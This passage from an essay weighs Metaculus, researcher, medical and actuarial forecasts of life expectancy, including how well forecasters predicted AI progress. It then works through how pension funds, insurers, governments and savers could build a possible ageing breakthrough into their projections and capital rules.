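| A treatment adds 25 years by 2067 | 52% (99) | 58% (104) |
| Someone born before 2001 reaches 150 | 29% (1,358) | |
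| Life-extending treatment widely available five years after AGI | 35% (49) | 65% (88) |

All of these forecasts predate the AI results of 2026, which may have changed them.

Forecasters disagree more than a single median shows. In December 2024 the middle half of the Metaculus forecasts for escape velocity ran from 2037 to 2151, and the combined forecast gave a 16% chance that it would not happen before 2500. For the 25-year gain, the middle half of users' answers ran from 25% to 80%. The medians also change quickly. In September 2025 the median Metaculus date for escape velocity was September 2050, and within a few weeks it moved back by almost four years, although only two more people had made forecasts. No trial result explains a change of that size, or the near doubling of the AGI forecast within a year.

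### Are the forecasts consistent?

Some of these expectations are fairly consistent with each other. The median answer on Metaculus for when any country will have a life expectancy at birth of at least 100 years is 2060 (*When will any country have a life expectancy at birth*, 2019). If the leading country had a life expectancy of 88 in 2054 and then gained a year every year, it would reach 100 in 2066. The six-year difference is small given how uncertain both dates are.

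Other forecasts are hard to reconcile. Metaculus also asks when lifespans will rise by more than 0.75 years per year, and 72 forecasters gave a median of June 2062. That is eight years later than the date forecast for a country to gain a full year per year, even though the lower target should come first. The two questions may define the gain differently, but readers can't tell that from the headline dates alone.

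The forecast about reaching 150 is a better test. People born in 2000 would be 54 if escape velocity arrived in 2054. If it then lasted, it would be surprising if none of the many millions born in the preceding decades lived to 150. The chance that someone reaches 150 should therefore be at least as high as the chance that escape velocity arrives by about then and lasts. Forecasters put the chance of someone reaching 150 at 29%, and the chance of escape velocity by the early 2050s at about 50%. They may expect progress to stall or a catastrophe to intervene. The groups who answered the two questions also differed. Nearly ten times as many people answered the question about 150, which resembles the bet between Austad and Olshansky, and enthusiasts for longevity research may make up more of the smaller group that answered the question about escape velocity.

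A third forecast also looks odd. In Metaculus' *What will be the longest verified human lifespan on record* (2018), 151 people gave a median of 125 years for the record on 1 January 2050. Anyone who will be 125 by then is already at least 101. If half of all people over 110 die each year, only about one 110-year-old in 33,000 reaches 125, so the median makes sense only if a treatment soon helps people who are already extremely old. The combined forecast also gives a 1.2% chance of a record below 115, an age that people have already passed, though small probabilities on such sites can be noise.

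None of this is compatible with official projections. Japanese life expectancy was about 84.3 years in 2025. If it rose at the UN's maximum rate of 0.1326 years per year, it would reach 100 in about 2143, more than eighty years after the Metaculus date. *Burden of disease scenarios by state in the USA, 2022–50*, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, projects a lower US life expectancy than the Trustees do, at 80.4 years in 2050, with a 95% range from 79.8 to 81.0. That range is far too narrow given past errors. The study also forecast 79.9 years in 2035, but US life expectancy had already reached 79.0 in 2024, and the provisional fall in death rates in 2025 probably added another half a year.

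Metaculus's most accurate forecasters are more cautious than its general users. In 2022 Metaculus asked about 20 forecasters from the site's top 2% to predict life expectancy in the G7 group of rich countries up to 2122. They saw only a small chance of escape velocity by 2052, which is close to the median date users later gave on the public question. For 2122, several took the UN's figure for 2100 and added ten years or more, in some cases 25. This is a reasonable way to express a guess, but they chose how many years to add by judgement alone.

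### What ageing researchers expect

Specialists in ageing ought to know more about the prospects for cures than AI experts or amateur forecasters. *Disagreement on foundational principles of biological aging* (Gladyshev, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reports 103 responses to a survey of people who attended a 2022 research conference on ageing. About 30% of respondents were professors, and nearly half were postdoctoral researchers or graduate students.

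The respondents disagreed about what ageing is. About 30% defined it as a loss of function over time, which was the most common answer, while others described accumulating damage, a rising risk of death or a biological programme. When asked what causes ageing, about 30% named damage and six people said they did not know. They also disagreed about when ageing starts, with 22% choosing the age of 20, 18% an early stage of the embryo and 16.5% conception.

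Life expectancy forecasters can ignore much of this dispute, because a treatment that lowers old people's death rates affects pension funds whatever biologists call it. The dispute matters more for judging whether a treatment is working. Survey respondents considered someone whose biological age, as measured by markers in the body, falls after giving up smoking. Slightly more said this person had not been rejuvenated than said they had, and only 13 were neutral. On Metaculus, 17 forecasters gave a 17% chance that an FDA-approved treatment will reverse biological age by ten years before 2032. That question could resolve as "yes" because of a change in an ageing clock, even if nobody lives longer.

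The survey also asked whether average lifespan in developed countries would rise by ten years or more within 20 years. Of the 103 respondents, 30 disagreed, two of them strongly, and slightly more agreed. Professors were more doubtful than students and postdocs. People who regarded ageing as a disease were more likely to expect the rise.

If "average lifespan" means period life expectancy, the optimists were almost certainly wrong. A gain of ten years in 20 is 0.5 years per year, well above the threshold for radical life extension. Death rates would have to fall by about 5% a year, as if every adult had become ten years younger by 2042, and regulators are unlikely to approve a new drug before about 2041. The statement didn't specify a measure, so some respondents may have been thinking of the lifespan that a newborn could expect by then. Still, researchers can know how cells age without knowing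 how slowly national death rates respond, so these answers are poor evidence about 2042.

### What doctors and the pensions industry expect

Johns Hopkins University asked medical researchers and clinicians how fast death rates would fall for each major cause, in a study that the Social Security Trustees use as a check. In a presentation, the Social Security Administration (2017) described the respondents' medium-term expectations as very similar to the Trustees'. It stressed that respondents could not have copied the Trustees' medium-term rates by cause, which had not yet been published. But the two groups were less independent than this suggests, because both knew the same past trends.

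The doctors were less optimistic than the Trustees about heart and artery disease in people over 50. They expected women's death rates from it to fall by 0.5% to 1.6% a year from 2009 to 2040, depending on age. That would be a marked slowdown, since those rates fell by 2.4% a year among American women aged 65 to 84 between 1979 and 2024. Older Americans' total death rates have indeed fallen much more slowly since 2009 than in the decade before.

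This gives the study some credibility on ordinary medicine, but the study provides almost no information about ageing treatments. If a cardiologist estimates future deaths from heart disease and an oncologist estimates those from cancer, neither has an obvious place to account for a drug that would reduce both. Their combined forecast therefore leaves out a breakthrough in ageing, even if they all think one is possible.

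The pension consultancy WTW took a similar approach to AI. WTW's *Artificial intelligence and pensions life expectancy* (2025) suggests how much particular advances over the next decade might add to the life expectancy of a whole population:

| Advance | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Widespread screening for many cancers | 2 months |
| Drug that slows the onset of Alzheimer's disease | Less than 1 month |
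| Drug that cures Alzheimer's disease | 3 months |
| Cancer treatments twice as effective, thanks to vaccines | 6 months |

By WTW's estimates, screening, an Alzheimer's cure and better cancer treatment would together add 11 months to life expectancy, about as much as official forecasters already expect from a decade of ordinary progress. WTW calls the figures subjective, advises readers to be very sceptical of them and warns that the gains may overlap.

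People in the industry seem to pay little attention to research on ageing. *Longevity expectations in the pension fund, insurance, and employee benefits industries* (Zhavoronkov, 2015) surveyed members of an international association of employee benefits professionals. On average they expected to live to 87.4, close to the ONS's cohort life expectancy of 86.9 for British boys born in 2024. Of the 94 who answered a question about biomedical discoveries such as gene therapy, 70% said news of such discoveries would affect their expectations only weakly. 29% said their companies would not include the possible effects of such discoveries in their estimates.

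Zhavoronkov calls this shortsighted. But life expectancy rose slowly over the following decade, and companies that ignored news about ageing research lost nothing. The real test of ignoring it would be a successful human trial, and there hasn't been one. It is more worrying that 35 respondents said their companies could remain solvent at any life expectancy. That may be true of a consultancy, but it can hardly be true of a fund that has promised people an income for life.

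The survey is weak evidence of what actuaries in particular expect. About one in twelve of the association's 1,200 members replied, and only 29 of the 100 usable responses came from people who had studied actuarial science. Zhavoronkov worked for a charity that promotes research on ageing, and de Grey helped with the manuscript.

### How much these judgements are worth

People who choose to answer a question about living to 150 are probably more interested in the idea than most, and people who attend a conference on ageing have built their careers on the hope that ageing can be treated. They may be right, but a survey of them can't show what a neutral expert would think.

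They also have little reason to work hard on distant questions. In the 2022 project with its best forecasters, Metaculus also ran a public tournament, which offered $8,000 for accuracy on one-year forecasts and another $8,000 on three-year forecasts. For 2032, 2052 and 2122, the only prize was $4,000 for good comments. The escape velocity question stays open until the year 2500, so someone who thinks it will never happen cannot be proved right before then. The 2022 project's life expectancy question would be void if humanity died out or civilisation collapsed, so those forecasts assume that neither happens.

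Vague wording makes the answers even harder to use. If a treatment were introduced in 2055, nobody could have observed it adding 25 years to anyone's life by 2067, so someone would have to decide whether a projected gain counted. "Widely available" and "sustained" are also open to interpretation.

Metaculus users have done poorly on the few ordinary life expectancy questions that can be checked. When benjsmith (2022) asked *What will the US life expectancy be in 2023?*, the combined forecast of 46 people was 77.6 years, and the answer was 78.4. In July 2025, 19 people gave a median of July 2029 for Metaculus' *When will the US life expectancy at birth exceed 78.8?* (2023). But Stobbe (2026) reports in *Life is actually getting better—and longer—for Americans* that it was already 79 in 2024, after deaths from Covid, overdoses, heart disease and cancer all fell. Both forecasts were too pessimistic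 about recovery from the pandemic, so they are weak evidence on whether Metaculus users are too optimistic about ageing.

The best evidence from scored forecasts on the accuracy of long-range forecasters comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament brought together 169 people, some specialists and others "superforecasters" with unusually good records on earlier questions. By mid-2025, 38 of their shorter-term forecasts could be scored. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

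Both underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models then achieved on three tests:

| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

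Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

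The same tournament participants overestimated progress in climate technology, which, like medicine, has to be built, tested and paid for in the physical world, so we shouldn't conclude that forecasters have underestimated medicine as well. It is fairer to raise the chance of rapid AI progress and leave the panel's two life expectancy figures alone. If the rapid scenario had a 60% chance and the slow one 10%, the rough average for 2100 would rise from just under 90 to about 92.5. Even a large error about the speed of AI progress would therefore move the panel's implied forecast by less than three years. An error about what AI can do for old people could move it much further, and no scored question has tested forecasts of that.

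More debate may not settle the matter either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the tournament argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side moved the other much. AI systems cannot yet replace human forecasters in predicting life expectancy in 2100 if AI progress is rapid, because that is a conditional forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the problems still to be solved.

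## How to include a possible breakthrough in a forecast

A forecaster who sees a 10% chance that an ageing treatment will add five years to life expectancy by 2055 should hardly change the central projection but raise the top of the range by about two and a half years. How much this matters depends on who uses the forecast. An insurer that has promised people an income for life could run out of capital after a large breakthrough, while a 35-year-old saver could fund five extra years of life by working one to three years longer.

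### The four choices

| Choice | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Leave breakthroughs out | Where ordinary progress leads | That a breakthrough could happen |
| Raise the long-term improvement rate | A higher average | That the gain will probably be either zero or large |
| Publish a separate scenario | What a breakthrough would cost | How likely it is |
| Give it a probability and mix it in | Size and likelihood together | How little evidence supports the probability |

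Official forecasters mostly leave breakthroughs out. The advantage is that anyone can check the projection against past death rates.

Raising the improvement rate is easy because most models already take it as an input. A 10% chance of gaining five years of life expectancy by 2055 adds half a year on average. Under the Gompertz law, ONS would have to raise its long-term rate from 1.1% to about 1.3% a year to add that half year. The projection would then be half a year too high if no treatment arrived and four and a half years too low if one did. The extra gains would also start immediately, although no ageing treatment is likely to win approval before about 2035.

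Presenting a breakthrough as a separate scenario keeps it from blurring the main forecast, but readers then have to judge its probability themselves. Some will ignore the scenario and others will treat it as a prediction. Forecasters can avoid this by including the breakthrough in the main forecast, weighted by its probability, but nobody can calculate that probability from data.

### An illustrative example

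All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the ordinary forecast for 2055 is a life expectancy of 85, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 90% chance that the true figure will be between 82.5 and 87.5. Now add a 10% chance of a treatment that raises life expectancy by five years:

1. Simulate 1,000 futures from the ordinary forecast.
2. Choose 100 of them at random and add five years to each.
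3. Put all 1,000 back together and read off the new average, median and range.

As a formula,

chance that life expectancy is below x = 0.9 · F(x) + 0.1 · F(x − 5)

where F(x) is the chance that it would be below x without the treatment. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities. The 95th percentile is the level that life expectancy has a 5% chance of exceeding, and the last column gives the level it has a 1-in-200 chance of exceeding.

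| Chance of the treatment | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | 1-in-200 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 88.9 |
| 2% | 85.1 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 91.0 |
| 10% | 85.5 | 85.2 | 90.0 | 92.5 |
| 30% | 86.5 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 93.2 |

The mean rises by five years times the probability of the treatment. The median moves much less, because most simulated futures are unchanged. The 95th percentile jumps once the probability passes about 5%, because the highest 5% of outcomes then come almost entirely from futures with the treatment. If the probability is 2%, publishing only a 90% range would hide almost all of the treatment's effect, even though the 1-in-200 level would rise by more than two years.

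The example's standard deviation of 1.5 years is probably too small for 2055, because British forecasts looking twenty years ahead have missed by 1.5 to 2.5 years on average. The example also assumes that a treatment would add five years, but a real one could add anything from a month to a decade. Five years is a demanding assumption. In the earlier calculations for 2050, only a treatment that made people ten years younger and spread as fast as HIV drugs added that much.

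### Evidence that should change the probability

A probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Moving from 2% to 10% therefore takes evidence that is about five times as likely to appear when a breakthrough is coming as when one isn't. Moving from 10% to 30% takes evidence that is about four times as likely.

Suppose that by 2035 a randomised trial shows that a treatment halves old people's death rates. Say the chance of such a result is 60% if a breakthrough will raise life expectancy by 2055, and 10% if it won't, because a treatment can succeed in a trial and still prove too dangerous or expensive for wide use. The result would then multiply the odds of a breakthrough by six. A forecaster who had put the probability at 2% should raise it to 11%, and one who had put it at 10% should raise it to 40%. If no trial had shown such a result by 2035, the forecaster who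 started at 10% should go down to about 5%.

Few results are this informative. These are rough judgements about some that could arrive in the next decade:

| Result | Effect on the probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer deaths in a large randomised trial | Large rise |
| Whole-body reprogramming tested in people for several years without tumours | Large rise |
| A second laboratory lengthens the lives of normal mice by reprogramming | Small rise |
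| A controlled trial confirms that ER-100 improves sight | Small rise |
| A drug lowers readings on ageing clocks | Almost none |
| Tumours in patients given reprogramming genes | Large fall |
| No whole-body rejuvenation treatment in late-stage trials by 2040 | Large fall |

Ageing clocks are among the weakest evidence because their readings can fall whether or not a drug delays death. Related results aren't independent, so if five rapamycin-like drugs work in mice, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

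### What actuaries propose

In April 2025 the Society of Actuaries, an American professional body, published *The Potential Impact of AI on Human Longevity*. Its nine essays discuss how AI might lengthen lives and what actuaries should do about it, and they include examples of most of the four choices.

Kailan Shang, who works for the insurance consultancy Aon, uses separate scenarios in which life expectancy rises by 5, 10 or 20 years. Shang thinks pension systems could manage the 5-year rise, which is spread over 20 to 30 years, with ordinary updates to their assumptions. Many pension plans could not survive the 20-year rise without drastic reform. Shang doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, so a pension fund can't tell how much it should pay to protect itself against them.

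Gordon Woo, of the risk-modelling company Moody's, in effect raises the improvement rate. American life expectancy rose by 3.3 years between 1990 and 2015, and health economists attribute 35% of that gain to drugs. Woo expects AI to halve the time it takes to develop a drug, and suggests a gain of five years between 2030 and 2055. Doubling the contribution of drugs would give about four and a half years, so the remaining half a year or so has to come from better diagnosis and public health. A five-year gain would be only one to three years more than official American projections imply for a period of that length. Woo's estimate also assumes that twice as many drugs would bring twice the benefit, although some of them would treat the same patients for the same diseases.

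Nate Worrell and Lisanne Horvat-Gitsels, also of Moody's, ran 100,000 simulations of five influences on death rates, from lifestyle to anti-ageing treatments. Without a special allowance for AI, the median remaining life of a 50-year-old man was 33.7 years. When they assumed that AI would improve all five, the median rose to 35.9. Every simulation in the second run includes the AI effect, so the higher median isn't weighted by the probability that the effect will occur. Anti-ageing treatments on their own added only 0.3 years. That figure assumes that progress expected in 50 years arrives in 37, and the two researchers call such improvements "quite speculative".

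Peik Hong Tan, an actuary at Swiss Re, recommends caution because AI has not yet visibly affected death rates. Tan would allow margins in the improvement rates and widen them as evidence comes in. Tan also points out that if death rates fall faster than expected, a company that pays annuities (incomes for life) loses money, while one that sells life insurance gains. An assumption that is cautious for one product can therefore be reckless for the other, so the forecaster needs to know what the company has sold.

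In *How Might the Use of AI to Improve Life Expectancy Impact Traditional Actuarial Methods*, the longevity actuary Emily Dave (2025) describes two ways an insurer could account for a possible breakthrough. Actuaries could include the effects of AI in the best estimate, which is the amount the insurer expects to pay out, or treat them as a low-probability event that should be covered by capital, the extra money the insurer holds against unlikely losses. Dave leaves the choice open.

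Under Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, the best estimate is the probability-weighted average of future payments. A 10% chance of much longer lives therefore belongs in that average, just as a 10% chance of a flood belongs in the price of home insurance. Including breakthroughs does have drawbacks, which make a good case for using capital instead. The best estimate would change with every exciting trial, and customers would pay for treatments that might never exist.

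Dave also wants actuaries to forecast the causes of change, such as smoking or the use of AI in medicine, and combine those forecasts into a projection. They would then have to state their assumptions about each cause. Dave argues that such judgements could be more reliable than extrapolation when a technology has no precedent. That may be true, but American forecasts based on expert judgement have done worse than simple extrapolation, so the method is still unproven.

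### Europe's longevity stress test

European insurers already hold capital in case people live longer than expected. Article 138 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015) requires insurers using the standard method to calculate how much they would lose if death rates suddenly and permanently fell by 20%. In 2018, the EU's insurance regulator recommended keeping the figure at 20% (*EIOPA Second Set Advice*). Revised rules apply from 30 January 2027, according to XBRL International's *EIOPA completes Solvency II Review mandate* (2026). They make large changes to the tests for interest rates and investments but appear to keep the 20% longevity figure.

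A sudden 20% fall is severe compared with ordinary progress, which takes about twenty years to lower death rates that much at ONS's long-term rate. It is mild compared with a treatment for ageing. This table uses the same 60-year-old as the earlier Gompertz examples:

| Change at age 60 | Extra years of life |
|---|---|
| European stress test: death rates 20% lower | 1.9 |
| Ageing slows by 20% | 3.4 |
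| Person becomes ten years younger | 8.8 |

Solvency II aims to ensure that insurers can survive all but the worst 1 in 200 years. An insurer would take most of the loss from a breakthrough when the news came out, because it would have to revalue its promised payments long before its customers had lived any longer. Suppose the news is equally likely to come in any of the next twenty years. A 10% chance of a breakthrough over the whole period then means about a 1-in-190 chance each year, which is just likely enough for the standard to cover. The yearly chance is about 1 in 990 if the total is 2%, and about 1 in 57 if it is 30%.

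The argument for holding capital against a breakthrough works if its probability is 10% or 30%, but not if it is 2%. An insurer that assumed 2% would barely change its best estimate, and the 1-in-200 rule would not require it to hold any capital for the breakthrough. Its managers would consider the breakthrough only if it were presented as a separate scenario.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269* (2026) requires insurers to have procedures against relying too heavily on past events when they estimate climate risks. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *European Commission Consultation on Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2025) goes further, asking for best estimates and capital requirements to combine past data with expert judgement about emerging risks in general. Ageing treatments would count as an emerging risk.

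### Who pays when the forecast is wrong

The next table compares the two possible mistakes for a treatment that adds five years of life. The figures are rough, and the calculations follow.

| User | Ignores the treatment, and it arrives | Plans for the treatment, and it never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Pension fund | About 14% short of money | Employers have paid in about 14% too much |
| Government | Each pension costs about a quarter more | People wait about 3.5 years too long for a pension |
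| Saver aged 35 | Retirement income 8–13% lower, or one to three more years of work | Has saved about 9–15% more than necessary |

A pension fund that has promised fixed payments can't reduce them when people live longer. *Breaking the Dam* (Faragher, 2023) estimates how much treatments based on mouse experiments would add to the cost of an annuity for a 65-year-old American woman. Two extra years of life would add 8%, six would add 16% and ten would add 25%. Five years would add about 14%. The cost rises more slowly than the years because the extra payments are far in the future, so money invested today has time to grow. The two-, six- and ten-year scenarios would cost British company pension schemes, which then owed £1.5 trillion, between £120 billion and £375 billion.

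If the schemes included in their forecasts a 10% chance of a treatment that adds five years of life, they would set aside another 1.4%, or £21 billion. That would be the right amount on average, but they would still be about £190 billion short if the treatment arrived. An insurer can rely on averages for house fires because only a few customers have one each year. A treatment for ageing would affect every pension scheme in the country at once, so schemes need to know the size of the worst case as well as the average.

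Reinsurance might not help much either. In the *Longevity Bulletin* (2026) of the IFoA, Britain's professional body for actuaries, Richard Faragher and Guy Coughlan describe an extreme scenario in which a combination of drugs adds 11.7 years to life expectancy for people who start it at 65. Under the Gompertz law, a gain that large would require death rates to fall by about three-quarters. Faragher and Coughlan estimate that most companies selling annuities would lose more than all their capital, and that their reinsurers could fail too. The scenario assumes that a result like the one for rapamycin and trametinib in mice would carry over to people, which is very optimistic. It is useful for testing whether insurers and reinsurers would survive, but it would be a poor basis for pricing an annuity.

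Companies can also write contracts that depend less on the forecast. Stefanos Orfanos, in one of the Society of Actuaries' prize-winning essays, points to annuities whose payments adjust when customers as a group live longer than expected. The customers then carry some of the risk, but they may prefer that to an insolvent insurer. Such contracts don't help with guarantees companies have already sold.

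A government can revise its plans, which makes it less dangerous to wait and see whether a breakthrough happens. British law requires a review of the State Pension age at least every six years. Suppose the government wants people to spend 31% of adult life, counted from age 20, drawing a pension. A five-year rise in life expectancy would then justify raising the pension age by about three and a half years. Including a 10% chance of that rise in the forecast would raise the pension age by only four months, and a 2% chance would raise it by less than one month.

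Raising the pension age too early harms people who can't get the years back. The *Longevity Bulletin* warns that those in poor health, who already have shorter lives, may lose the largest share of their pension years. It also argues against tying the pension age to life expectancy by an automatic formula, because a small change in an assumption about the distant future can have a large effect. *Calibrating tomorrow* likewise says that assuming faster improvement could bring forward an increase in the pension age "by many years". A government would do better to leave a possible ageing treatment out of the formula, publish a scenario for it and act when there is evidence from trials.

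A 35-year-old saver has the most time to adjust. Suppose this person plans to retire at 67 with enough money for a fixed income until 92, and the savings earn 5% a year. If the money has to last until 97 instead, the income will be 8% lower. Saving about 9% more would make up the difference, and so would retiring 16 months later. If the savings earn only 2%, the income will be 13% lower and the saver would have to work about three years longer to make up the difference. Someone who had taken a treatment that slowed ageing might well be healthy enough to work that long.

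For people near retirement, ordinary uncertainty about their own lifespan is a bigger problem than a possible breakthrough. Philip Clark, writing in the same bulletin, calculates how much a 67-year-old Australian man can spend each year from A$100,000. He can spend A$8,750 if he accepts a 50% chance of outliving his money, but only A$6,650 if he wants that chance to be 10%. An annuity would pay him A$7,330 a year for life. It would also pass the risk of a breakthrough extending his life to the insurer, as long as the insurer stayed solvent.

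### Risks in the other direction

*Calibrating tomorrow* lists several things that could make lives shorter than expected, including pandemics, antibiotic resistance and health systems that can't treat people in time. It gives no figure for any of them, but we can roughly estimate their scale.

A pandemic usually affects a long-range forecast less than people expect. American life expectancy fell by more than two years because of Covid but had fully recovered by 2024. If a similar pandemic came every fifty years and lowered life expectancy for three years each time, it would have about a 6% chance of affecting the figure for 2055, which would lower the mean forecast by only about a month and a half.

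Antibiotic resistance could do more lasting damage. Death rates among older American men fell by about 23% between 1936 and 1954, when antibiotics came into use, though living standards were rising too. If resistance reversed a quarter of that progress, death rates would rise by about 7%, and life expectancy would fall by about eight months. European insurers also test for a permanent 15% rise in death rates, which would reduce life expectancy by about a year and a half.

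A long stall in medical progress would matter most for a forecast to 2055. If death rates stopped falling now, British life expectancy would end up about three years below the official path. Suppose the illustrative forecast gave this a 10% chance, alongside the 10% chance of a treatment that adds five years. The mean (85.2) and median (85.0) would be almost the same as without either possibility, but the 90% range would widen from 82.5–87.5 to 81.6–90.0.

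Adding both breakthroughs and setbacks to a forecast may count some setbacks twice, because a range based on past forecasting errors already allows for pandemics and stalls in life expectancy. That range doesn't allow for a treatment that reverses ageing, so a forecaster has more reason to add a breakthrough separately than to add another ordinary stall. There is also reason to add a setback with no recent precedent, such as the loss of most antibiotics.

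### If every probability is a guess

Many forecasters will object that nobody can justify 10% over 2% or 30%. The data can't settle the choice. Ageing treatments have no record of success from which to calculate a rate, and people who have studied the subject disagree widely. A precise-looking number could also give false authority to a decision made for other reasons. For example, a government that wanted to cut pension spending could choose 30%, and few voters would be able to challenge it.

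The usual objection to leaving out a breakthrough is that this sets its probability to zero, which is also a guess and almost certainly a wrong one. The objection is strong against a forecast presented as covering the full range of outcomes. The UN's prediction intervals, for example, come from simulated futures without an ageing treatment, so they set the probability of one to zero.

The reply is much weaker against a central projection. If the forecaster means the projection as a median, leaving out a 10% chance of a breakthrough that adds five years causes an error of only 0.2 years, far smaller than the usual forecasting error. ONS doesn't attach probabilities to its high and low variants either, so it can leave out a breakthrough without implying that one is impossible, as long as it says it has done so.

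Instead of choosing a single probability, forecasters can also publish results for 2%, 10% and 30%, as in the table above, and let users see whether the difference would change what they do. It matters little for the pension age, where the adjustment ranges from about one month to one year, and a 35-year-old can reasonably make the same plan at all three. But an annuity company's yearly risk ranges from 1 in 990 to 1 in 57, so it has to decide which probability is closest to the truth before it knows how much capital to hold.
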